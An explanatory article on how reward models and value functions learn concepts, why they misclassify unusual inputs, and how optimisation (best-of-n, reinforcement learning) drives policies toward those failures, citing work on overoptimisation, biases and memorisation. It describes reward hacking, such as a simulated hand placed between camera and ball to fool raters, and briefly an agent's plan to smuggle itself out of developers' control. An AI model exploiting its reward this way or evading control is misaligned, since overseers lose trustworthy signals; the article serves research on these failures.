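# Edge Cases at the Boundary of Learned Concepts in Reward and Value Models, and Whether They Can Be Found

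## Reward models, value functions and what it means to find a boundary failure

Many machine-learning systems have to recognise a category that nobody can write down as a rule, such as "helpful answer" or "safe plan". Developers instead train a model on examples of the category and use its output to guide another system. Such a model can be right about nearly every ordinary case and still give a high score to a strange input that no person would put in the category. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for these errors in three top-performing models for scoring text. They found high scores for answers with no punctuation and for answers with random text in the middle. It is much less clear whether any search can find all, or even most, of these errors.

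The trained model is usually a reward model or a value function. A reward model scores outputs, and developers use the scores as the target when they optimise another model. A value function is an agent's own learned estimate of how good a state or plan is.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to perform behaviours that are hard to score with a handwritten formula, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose which looked better. A neural network learned to predict their choices while the agent learned to maximise the network's predictions, and about an hour of human time was enough. The paper also reported that collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

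Language-model developers use the same method and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is normally a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, built its reward model from a language model with 72 billion parameters and got the best results from a single pass through the preference data.

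Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y_c$ that the rater chose and an answer $y_r$ that the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

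$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A prompt in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. In one pair of answers, the first is correct and the second has a 10 where the 8 should be. Suppose the reward model gives them 2.0 and 0.5 (invented scores). The probability it assigns to the correct answer being preferred is then $\sigma(2.0 - 0.5) = \sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset, and that average has no term for an answer that appears in no pair.

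Scores of 102 and 100.5 produce the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 0.5, because the loss depends only on the difference. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own. Since both answers in a pair share a prompt, the zero point can also shift from one prompt to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. It recommends checking the reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration (whether predicted preferences of 80% come true about 80% of the time) and the behaviour of the system that developers train with it.

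Once trained, the reward model stands in for the human raters. The language model under optimisation, known as the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Bukharin and colleagues give the usual objective, which the policy $\pi$ should make as large as possible on average over prompts and answers:

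$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the starting policy $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift. The human raters do not appear in this formula, so if the reward model gives high scores to answers they would have hated, the objective still pulls the policy towards those answers.

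### An agent's own value function

Reward often comes late. A language model gets its score when the answer is finished, and a robot may get one only at the end of a long job. To choose a step before then, an agent needs an estimate of the reward still to come, and the value function supplies it. For a half-written answer, Nikulkov defines the ideal value as the expected final score given the prompt and the text so far:

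$$V(x, y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\,\big]$$

In the Fibonacci example the value should stay high through "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5" and drop when the next number is 10.

An ordinary reward model cannot reliably judge unfinished answers. Nikulkov cut the answers in each pair in half and checked how often the better one still scored higher. With standard reward models it did so 48% to 60% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding two terms to the loss raised the figure to as much as 88.9%, so a single network can serve as both reward model and value function. The training signals still differ, because a reward model learns from human judgements while a value function learns from rewards. The value function therefore inherits any errors in the reward and can add its own.

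When an agent plans, its value function influences its choices more directly than its reward function does. Steven Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack* that an agent generally evaluates a complex plan with its learned value function, while the reward function applies only after the plan has been carried out. Training brings the two into closer agreement on situations the agent has already met, but they diverge on unfamiliar ones. Byrnes gives the example that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. The brain's reward signal would rate the drug as good, but these people refuse it because their learned value function rates it as bad.

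Now imagine an agent whose designers wanted it to make diamonds, and whose value function also gives a high rating to some cheaper stone. The reward function can correct the mistake only after the agent has made the stones. That may be tolerable for stones. Byrnes worries about plans for which an after-the-fact correction comes too late, such as a plan to smuggle a copy of the agent out of its developers' control. (He also calls the value function a "learned reward model", an overlap of terms that can mislead.)

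### The failure as a set

Let $X$ be the set of all possible inputs; for a reward model these are all pairs of a prompt and an answer. The target concept $T$ is the part of $X$ that the designers want the model to recognise. The learned concept $L$ is the part that the trained model in fact treats as instances. A boundary failure is an input that lies in $L$ and outside $T$:

$$B = L \setminus T$$

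These are false positives. The opposite errors, good answers with low scores, make up $T \setminus L$.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a reward model as a text classifier, but turning a score into a yes-or-no category requires a cut-off, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. Bukharin and colleagues set a threshold $\tau(x)$ for each prompt, equal to the average score of the starting policy's answers. $L$ is then the set of all pairs for which $r(x,y) > \tau(x)$.

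They use a second scorer, which they call "gold", to stand in for $T$. In the strict version of their test, an answer is a failure if it scores above average on the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold scorer. A looser version compares two answers and counts a failure when the reward model and the gold scorer rank them in opposite orders. This version needs no threshold, but they found that two similar answers can meet it by chance. It also doesn't show whether the reward model scored the worse answer too high or the better one too low.

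*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that ranked first on a public leaderboard at the time. Rewriting answers to political questions with three spaces between the words raised their scores by 0.41 on average in one batch, but a language model acting as judge preferred the spaced-out versions only about 3% of the time. The text was otherwise nearly the same, so this failure sits very close to ordinary answers. Other failures lie far from anything in the training data, so "boundary" here does not mean a thin strip around the edge of the target concept.

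False positives do more harm than false negatives once optimisation starts, because optimisation moves the policy towards high scores. Training makes a bad answer more common if it gets an undeserved high score, whereas the policy can usually replace a good answer that gets an undeserved low score with another good one. But false negatives also do harm when they affect a whole class of good answers. A reward model that marked down every frank answer to a medical question would train the policy to be uselessly cautious.

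### Why high accuracy is compatible with a large failure region

A hypothetical reward model uses a score threshold to recognise helpful answers. Its developers test it on 10,000 ordinary answers. Another 1,000 answers contain stray symbols or odd spacing, and the process that generated the test set never produces them.

| | Ordinary answers (the test set) | Strange answers (never sampled) |
|---|---:|---:|
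| Helpful, scored as helpful | 4,995 | 20 |
| Unhelpful, scored as unhelpful | 4,995 | 100 |
| Unhelpful, scored as helpful (boundary failures) | 5 | 880 |
| Helpful, scored as unhelpful | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,000** |
| **Accuracy** | **99.9%** | **12%** |

The developers would correctly report an accuracy of 99.9%. Accuracy is an average over the distribution that supplies the test inputs, so a region with no probability under that distribution doesn't affect it. Training, however, rewards the policy for every answer above the threshold. Among ordinary answers, 5 of the 5,000 above the threshold are failures. Among strange answers (the right-hand column), 880 of 900 are. If the policy drifts toward strange answers, nearly all the reward it gets for them will be for bad answers.

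Real reward models have a baseline accuracy below 99.9%. Nikulkov's standard models put the better answer first in 83.9% of unseen pairs at the smallest size and 93.5% at the largest. Those figures measure the ranking of pairs, which is a different task from sorting single answers, and some of the shortfall is probably due to noise in the labels. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. The right-hand column has real counterparts too. *reWordBench* (2025) transformed the inputs of a standard benchmark of answer pairs and found that ranking accuracy fell, in many cases to below random guessing. The more adversarial transformations usually caused the largest drops, though natural ones also caused large drops.

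### Three meanings of "findable"

The easiest goal in searching for the 885 boundary failures in the table is to find one. Confirming any of the five in the test set would refute a claim that the model has none, but it would not show how many others there are.

A more ambitious search aims to find most of the failures, so its success is measured by recall, the share of existing failures that it finds. In the invented table, inspecting every error in the test set finds 5 of 885 failures, a recall of about 0.6%. In practice, nobody knows the total number of failures. Wang and colleagues addressed this by deliberately putting biases into a reward model and checking whether their search recovered them, which measures recall for planted flaws but leaves some doubt about natural ones. Recall also depends on whether patterns or individual inputs are counted. Triple spacing is one pattern but covers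 many millions of inputs, so a search can have high recall on patterns while finding almost none of the inputs.

The strongest result would be a certificate, a proof that a stated set of inputs contains no failures. Its usefulness depends on which inputs are in the set. The developers in the example could correct their five failures, recheck all 10,000 test answers and have a valid certificate for those answers, while the 880 failures outside that set remained.

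Any of these results requires a source of candidates, a judge that decides whether a candidate is an error, and a rule for stopping. How good each has to be depends on the goal. To find one failure, candidates can come from anywhere, even guesswork, the judge has to be right only once, and the search stops at the first confirmed case. For high recall, the source must have some chance of producing candidates in every part of the failure region. Even a judge with a small error rate can make many mistakes over thousands of candidates, and strange cases are hard to judge. Deciding when to stop requires an estimate of the failures that remain. A certificate has to cover every member of the stated set, which is usually far too large to list. The proof must therefore cover many members at once, and it needs a mathematical definition of failure instead of a judge's opinion. The work ends when the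 proof is complete or a counterexample is found.

In the search by Wang and colleagues, one language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might be raising the score. Over several rounds, it proposes variations on the most promising ones. A feature is kept if answers with it get higher scores from the reward model but worse judgments from a second language model, with both effects statistically significant on data not used in the search. Seventeen features passed this filter and a manual check, and ten of them held up on a further unseen test set. This is good evidence for those ten, but little evidence about features that the first language model never proposed.

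Bukharin and colleagues used a different stopping rule. They trained a policy to attack the reward model, added the successful attacks to the training data, trained a new reward model and attacked again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and they stopped. That is a reasonable point to stop running that attack, but it doesn't prove that the model has no failures left, since a search that gets its candidates from another source could still find some.

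## Why a concept can fit its examples and fail on unusual cases

Suppose someone has a numerical concept in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4 and 14 do not. The simplest rule that fits these labels is "all odd numbers". "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too, and so does "primes from 3 to 19". All three rules sort the six labelled numbers correctly, and they differ only on numbers that have no label:

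| Number | All odd numbers | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Primes from 3 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | yes | yes | no |
| 23 | yes | no | no |
| −1 | yes | no | no |
| 9<sup>999</sup> | yes | no | no |

If the target concept is "primes from 3 to 19", a learner that settles on "odd numbers from 3 to 19" has two boundary failures, 9 and 15. A learner that settles on "all odd numbers" has infinitely many. The labels cannot steer it away from either rule, since both rules fit them perfectly. The choice depends on the learner's built-in bias among rules that fit, which usually favours simple ones, and here the simplest rule has the most failures. (A designer could ask instead for a conservative concept, a simple rule that covers the positive examples and as little else as possible.)

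One more label, "9 is not an instance", would rule out both wrong rules, but someone has to think to ask about 9. Test numbers picked the same way as the first six may never include 9.

The same error matters more when the concept is a goal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, suggested making humans happy by giving AI systems the goal of making them smile. A system would learn to recognise smiles from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

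Every smile in the training pictures would belong to a human head of ordinary size. Because those properties never vary, a rule that ignores them fits the pictures as well as a rule that includes them. Under the rule that ignores them, molecular smiley faces count as smiles, just as 9<sup>999</sup> counts as an odd number. The faces are tiny because smaller faces allow more of them. This is an example of edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at a strange extreme. The exchange was a thought experiment, and it doesn't show that a system trained on photographs would learn that rule. Designers could add drawn and miniature faces as negative examples, but they would then have to think of every other property that never varied in the pictures.

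### Equal test scores, different concepts

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same ambiguity in neural networks. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently outside that domain.

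Reward models behave similarly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

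The models agreed much less about which answer was best. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16 candidates, they chose differently more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Two random choosers would differ about 94% of the time, so the models had learned a good deal in common. But their learned concepts were not the same, and disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues optimised a policy against one of the models. These reward models are small by current standards, at 220 million to 3 billion parameters, but within that range the differences between pretraining runs did not disappear as the models got larger.

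### Missing examples, shortcuts and mistaken labels

Some boundary failures come from missing examples. The triple-spaced political answers that Wang and colleagues found are probably an example. If no rater compared normal text with triple-spaced text, the preference data don't show how spacing should affect the score, and whatever effect the network learns is an accident of training. Once someone knows that spacing is the problem, labeling a few triple-spaced answers should fix it.

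A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't the reason for it. If raters like thorough answers and thorough answers tend to be long, length predicts the raters' choices almost as well as thoroughness does, and it is far easier to compute. When a training procedure is underspecified, different random seeds can produce different rules, but if there is a strong shortcut, every run can learn it. To keep a model from relying on length, developers need pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

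Systematic labelling mistakes are harder to correct, because more labels from the same raters reinforce them. In an early experiment with human feedback, developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball. This looked like grasping to the people giving feedback, so their labels favoured it even though the hand wasn't grasping the ball.

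Training favours a reward model that reproduces the raters' mistakes when those mistakes follow a pattern. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, raters choose the correct answer in 950 and the wrong answer in the other 50, where it sounds more confident. A reward model based only on correctness can at best give the correct answer a 95% chance of being preferred, which produces an average loss of about 0.20 per pair. A model that learns "correct, unless the wrong answer sounds more confident" can predict every label, so its loss can approach zero. Training therefore favours the second model, even though the first has learned the target concept exactly. If the 50 mistakes were random, no general rule would predict them and the second model would have no advantage.

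Researchers disagree about how far a network goes towards learning the labelling process. Some doubt that it learns the process, which is complicated and remote from anything the network observes. People don't work out that their brains have reward circuitry just from receiving rewards, and they rarely end up trying to stimulate it. Networks also seem to memorise exceptions to a simple rule more readily than they infer a hidden process behind them. The usual reply is that a network doesn't need to model the whole process, because a short rule such as "the hand appears to touch the ball" is enough to capture the raters' habits.

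That answer seems right for reward models, which developers train to predict raters' choices, but it is less clearly right for an agent's value function. An agent that learned about diamonds from human labels might keep an accurate concept of diamond and also come to prefer cut and polished ones, because the labellers favoured those. It would then have several overlapping concepts, and its behaviour would depend on how much weight each one had.

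There is a formal result about when preference data can expose the raters' mistakes. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that a text has a set of hidden factors and that each labeller's score is a weighted sum of some of them, plus noise. In their example, one labeller responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, so the two share factors 3 and 4. Write $Z_{A_k}$ for the factors that affect labeller $k$. With enough variety among texts and labellers, a learner can recover the information in the shared factors:

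$$\bigcap_{k=1}^{K} Z_{A_k}$$

These are the true reasons for preference only if, in addition, every labeller responds to all the true reasons and no irrelevant factor influences all the labellers. The learner can in principle separate confidence from quality when only some labellers favour confident answers. If all of them do, it cannot distinguish confidence from a true reason, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. The linear scores are a strong simplification. The experiments of Ng and colleagues also deal with the easier case in which developers can already measure the shortcut.

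### Errors in recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one, DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and gave each one a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

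| Reward model | Correct answer, ordinary length | Correct answer, padded |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, and it did well on padded answers only because it scores long answers higher. The recent models have the opposite bias, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for length. A rater might reasonably lower a correct answer's score for padding, but not below the score of a wrong answer.

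Hedging had a larger effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with unhedged wrong answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models and four question sets. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. We would expect this if raters reward confidence, but the experiment doesn't show where the bias came from.

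They also tested whether a user's opinion could change the scores. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The share of cases in which the models then favoured the user's wrong answer ranged from 23.7% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63.3% for DeBERTa, with AllenAI-Llama-8B at 58.3%. Since each model had ranked the same answers correctly without the suggestion, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failures.

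Some of these errors have a simple form inside the network. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged the network's internal states for padded answers and for ordinary ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $p$, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from each internal state $h$ before the network computed its score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

With this change, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that its earlier accuracy had depended on length. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also greatly reduced the penalty for hedging. However, it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The agreement shortcut seems to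 share its internal representation with something the reward model needs.

Most of these tests use questions with known answers, which makes errors easy to confirm. They also use fairly ordinary text. An answer with a hedge or some padding is much closer to the training data than the strange answers an optimiser can produce, so the results probably understate how badly the same models do on answers less like that data.

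### What the networks memorise

A reward model can fit an example by learning a general rule or by memorising the example. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured the difference on two preference datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs of answers, written by 21 language models. Community has about 137,000 pairs, all written by one language model. For each dataset they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 of them and absent for the other 5. Their measure of memorisation for a pair is the difference that its presence makes:

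$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If the reward models give the chosen answer a probability of 0.95 when they have trained on the pair and 0.90 when they have not, a general rule covers that pair. If the figures are 0.90 and 0.30, the general rule gets the pair wrong and the models have memorised an exception. (Both sets of figures are invented.)

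The models applied simple rules to unseen pairs, scoring answers higher if they were longer and more complex or if they complied with the request. They memorised many of the pairs that broke these rules. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised group included pairs in which the rater had preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. The models also memorised cases in which the rater preferred a refusal.

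A reward model can fit its examples and still fail on new ones if it memorises exceptions to a wrong rule. In the number example, a learner could respond to the label on 9 with the rule "all odd numbers except 9". Its training error would return to zero, but it would still be wrong about 15, 21 and 9<sup>999</sup>. Similarly, memorising that one brief answer is good does little to weaken a reward model's rule that longer answers are better.

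Verhoeven and colleagues also found that reward models memorised pairs where doing so was of little use. In PRISM, raters scored each answer from 1 to 100. Reward models did better on training pairs with a wider gap between the raters' two scores, but on held-out pairs the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. A likely reason is that the loss keeps falling as the model's own scores for the two answers move apart, so the model can lower its loss by pushing easy pairs further apart without learning anything about hard ones.

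Other memorised features came from how researchers had assembled the data. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour the style of generally popular language models, and they memorised the pairs in which a less popular one wrote the better answer. Fein and colleagues found a related weak correlation between rewards and how typical a text was of particular language models. In Community, the reward models memorised the preferences of users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

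The main experiments used a network with 1 billion parameters and updated only about 2% of them, although a smaller check on a 3-billion-parameter network gave similar results. The study trained the reward models for three passes over the data, although performance on held-out data peaked after one. A developer would normally have stopped earlier, so the study may overstate how much memorisation occurs in practice. The study found associations between features and memorisation, but did not test whether changing a feature would change what the network memorises.

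### Whether some categories are natural enough to learn

The more optimistic natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world's structure makes certain categories useful to almost any learner, so different learners, including humans, converge on them. If "diamond" is such a category, a network will already have the concept and won't have to pick it out from the countless rules that fit the labels.

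*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a 2022 essay, builds a training plan on this idea. The agent first learns about the world from a large body of data that includes people getting diamonds because they want them. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds. They also replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the agent for approaching those, so that "go to shiny objects" no longer fits the rewards. The easiest change during training is then to connect the agent's existing diamond concept to its movements. The agent steers towards prototypical diamonds, and developers don't have to define how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of molecules count.

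The number example applies less to a pretrained learner. Which rule is simplest depends on the concepts a learner already has, and if it has the concept "diamond", a rule that uses it is shorter than a list of properties such as hard, clear and shiny. But the goal involves more than that concept. Critics of the plan point out that it rewards approaching diamonds, so an agent could earn the rewards by wanting to be near diamonds without wanting to make more. The essay allows for mistaken rewards as long as they are rare, which deals with random errors better than with errors the labellers make consistently. It presents the plan as a plausible story with many invented details, and its list of open questions includes how to ensure that the diamond concept forms.

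The experiments described above are indirect evidence on whether learners converge. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues tended to agree on answers like those in their training data, but often disagreed on the answers that a policy gave after optimisation. The agreement is weak support for the hypothesis, since networks with the same design and preference data can agree for reasons unrelated to natural categories. The disagreement counts against convergence at the edges, because even learners this similar did not converge there.

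Agreement among reward models does not show that the concept they learned is correct. All five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues gave hedged answers lower scores and favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users, although the models came from different developers and base models. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds and optimised a policy against their average score. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but about 50% of the policy's answers after optimisation. The share was also about 50% when the policy was optimised against three of the five reward models individually. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when inputs are far from the training data.

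This evidence fits a modest version of the hypothesis, in which learners agree on the typical members of a category but disagree, or make the same mistakes, on unusual ones. Diamonds are also a favourable case because their crystal structure settles many doubtful examples, whereas "helpful answer" has no such structure and people disagree about its borderline cases. The diamond plan does not require the concept to be right on unusual cases, as long as the agent keeps to prototypical diamonds. Whether it would do so depends on how it searches for plans and how hard it optimises.

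## How optimisation reaches the misclassified cases

A boundary failure does harm only when the input that triggers it appears, and optimisation changes which inputs appear. The strange answers in the first section's table, for example, would have stayed harmless if the policy had kept writing ordinary ones.

### Extreme solutions and Goodhart's law

The molecular smiling faces in the previous section were a case of edge instantiation, in which the best-scoring solution lies at a strange extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains this by noting that when an optimiser maximises some features of a solution, it tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

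Suppose an agent is told to fill a cauldron and scores higher for adding more water. Its owner wants about four buckets, but 4,000 buckets score higher, so the agent floods the workshop. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent stays within the limit by building small machines that flood the workshop for it. Next, the owner changes the goal so that four buckets earn the full score and extra water earns nothing. The agent can still raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% by building machines that keep refilling it. Each correction rules out one extreme solution, but another extreme solution then scores highest.

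Optimisation makes misclassified cases a worse problem than ordinary ambiguity. An agent that picked at random from the cases its learned concept accepts would occasionally pick a strange one, but an optimiser picks strange cases whenever they score highest. A weak agent with the goal of making people smile might find no better option than making them happy, so it would pass every test. The claim that the highest score lies at a strange case is a generalisation from examples, not a proven rule, and a learned score could in principle peak at a good answer.

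Goodhart's law is the more general adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate several ways in which this can happen. The mildest is regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed:

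$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If both averages are zero and the variances are 1 and 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. An answer that scores 5 then has an expected quality of 4, and one that scores 10 has an expected quality of 8. The score overstates quality, but expected quality still rises with the score, so noise of this kind can never make further optimisation harmful.

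The extremal form of Goodhart's law can lead optimisation to the misclassified cases, because selection pushes the score into a region where its old relationship to quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this form into two cases. In the first, model insufficiency, the learned rule is a simplification that works well enough over the range of the data. Suppose the true quality of an answer of $x$ hundred words is $x - 0.1x^2$, and a developer who has only seen answers of 100 to 200 words fits the straight line $0.2 + 0.7x$.

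| Length in words | True quality | Fitted score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 500 | 2.50 | 3.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 7.20 |
| 1,200 | −2.40 | 8.60 |

The line is almost perfect on the data. Selecting for it helps at first, since 500-word answers are better than 200-word ones. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

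The second case is a change in regime, where the relationship itself differs in the far region. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it can handle. No amount of data from moderate winds would reveal this fault, whereas very precise measurements between 100 and 200 words might be enough to detect the curve in the table.

### One failure in a million

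Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one answer in a million from this policy is a boundary failure, and that it outscores everything else. The developer will then select it whenever it appears. With $p$ for the probability of the failure in a single sample, the chance that all $n$ samples miss it is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of selecting it is

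$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table also gives the distance from the starting policy in nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), calculated with the standard formula for best-of-$n$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$.

| Samples ($n$) | Chance of selecting the failure | Distance in nats |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 16 | 0.0016% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12.8 |
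| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 15.1 |

A developer who tested best-of-1,000 on a few prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. If the system then answered a million prompts that could each trigger a similar failure, it would give about 1,000 of these bad answers.

The assumption that the failure outscores everything else matters a great deal. If one answer in 10,000 is good and scores higher than the failure, the failure is selected only when it is sampled and none of those better answers are. Its chance of selection peaks at about 0.4%, near $n = 10{,}000$, and is practically zero at a million samples. Strong selection therefore skips most of the failure region and picks the failures with the very highest scores.

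Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards high-scoring answers instead of picking from a fixed pool. For the penalised objective in the first section, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and all answers except the failure have the same score. If the failure scores 1 point higher than the rest, its probability under the new policy is about 2%. This rises to 77% at 1.5 points and 99.8% at 2 points. The penalty keeps the failure rare until its score advantage passes a fairly sharp threshold, beyond which the penalty has almost no effect.

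A real training run may never find an answer that starts at one in a million, because it can only reinforce what the policy happens to write. But answers that partly resemble the failure may also score a little too high. Training makes those more common first, and each step can bring the failure closer. Once its probability has risen to one in a thousand, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including it. (Deliberate searches for failures can follow the same slope on purpose.)

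### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

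The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the measure of distance from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

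These coefficients are unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$ above. In the first formula, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. Larger proxies had smaller loss coefficients, and more preference data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not reach its peak noticeably sooner, but they tried only two sizes. Penalising distance worked like stopping early and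 did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, because the formula for regressional Goodhart effects cannot produce a fall. The inference is reasonable, but the curves are averages and don't identify the answers that lowered the score. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, so the experiments could not reveal any errors it shared with its proxies. The policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the paper advises against extrapolating the curves to more capable systems.

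Some newer methods adjust the policy directly on the preference pairs, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's comparisons of answers in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

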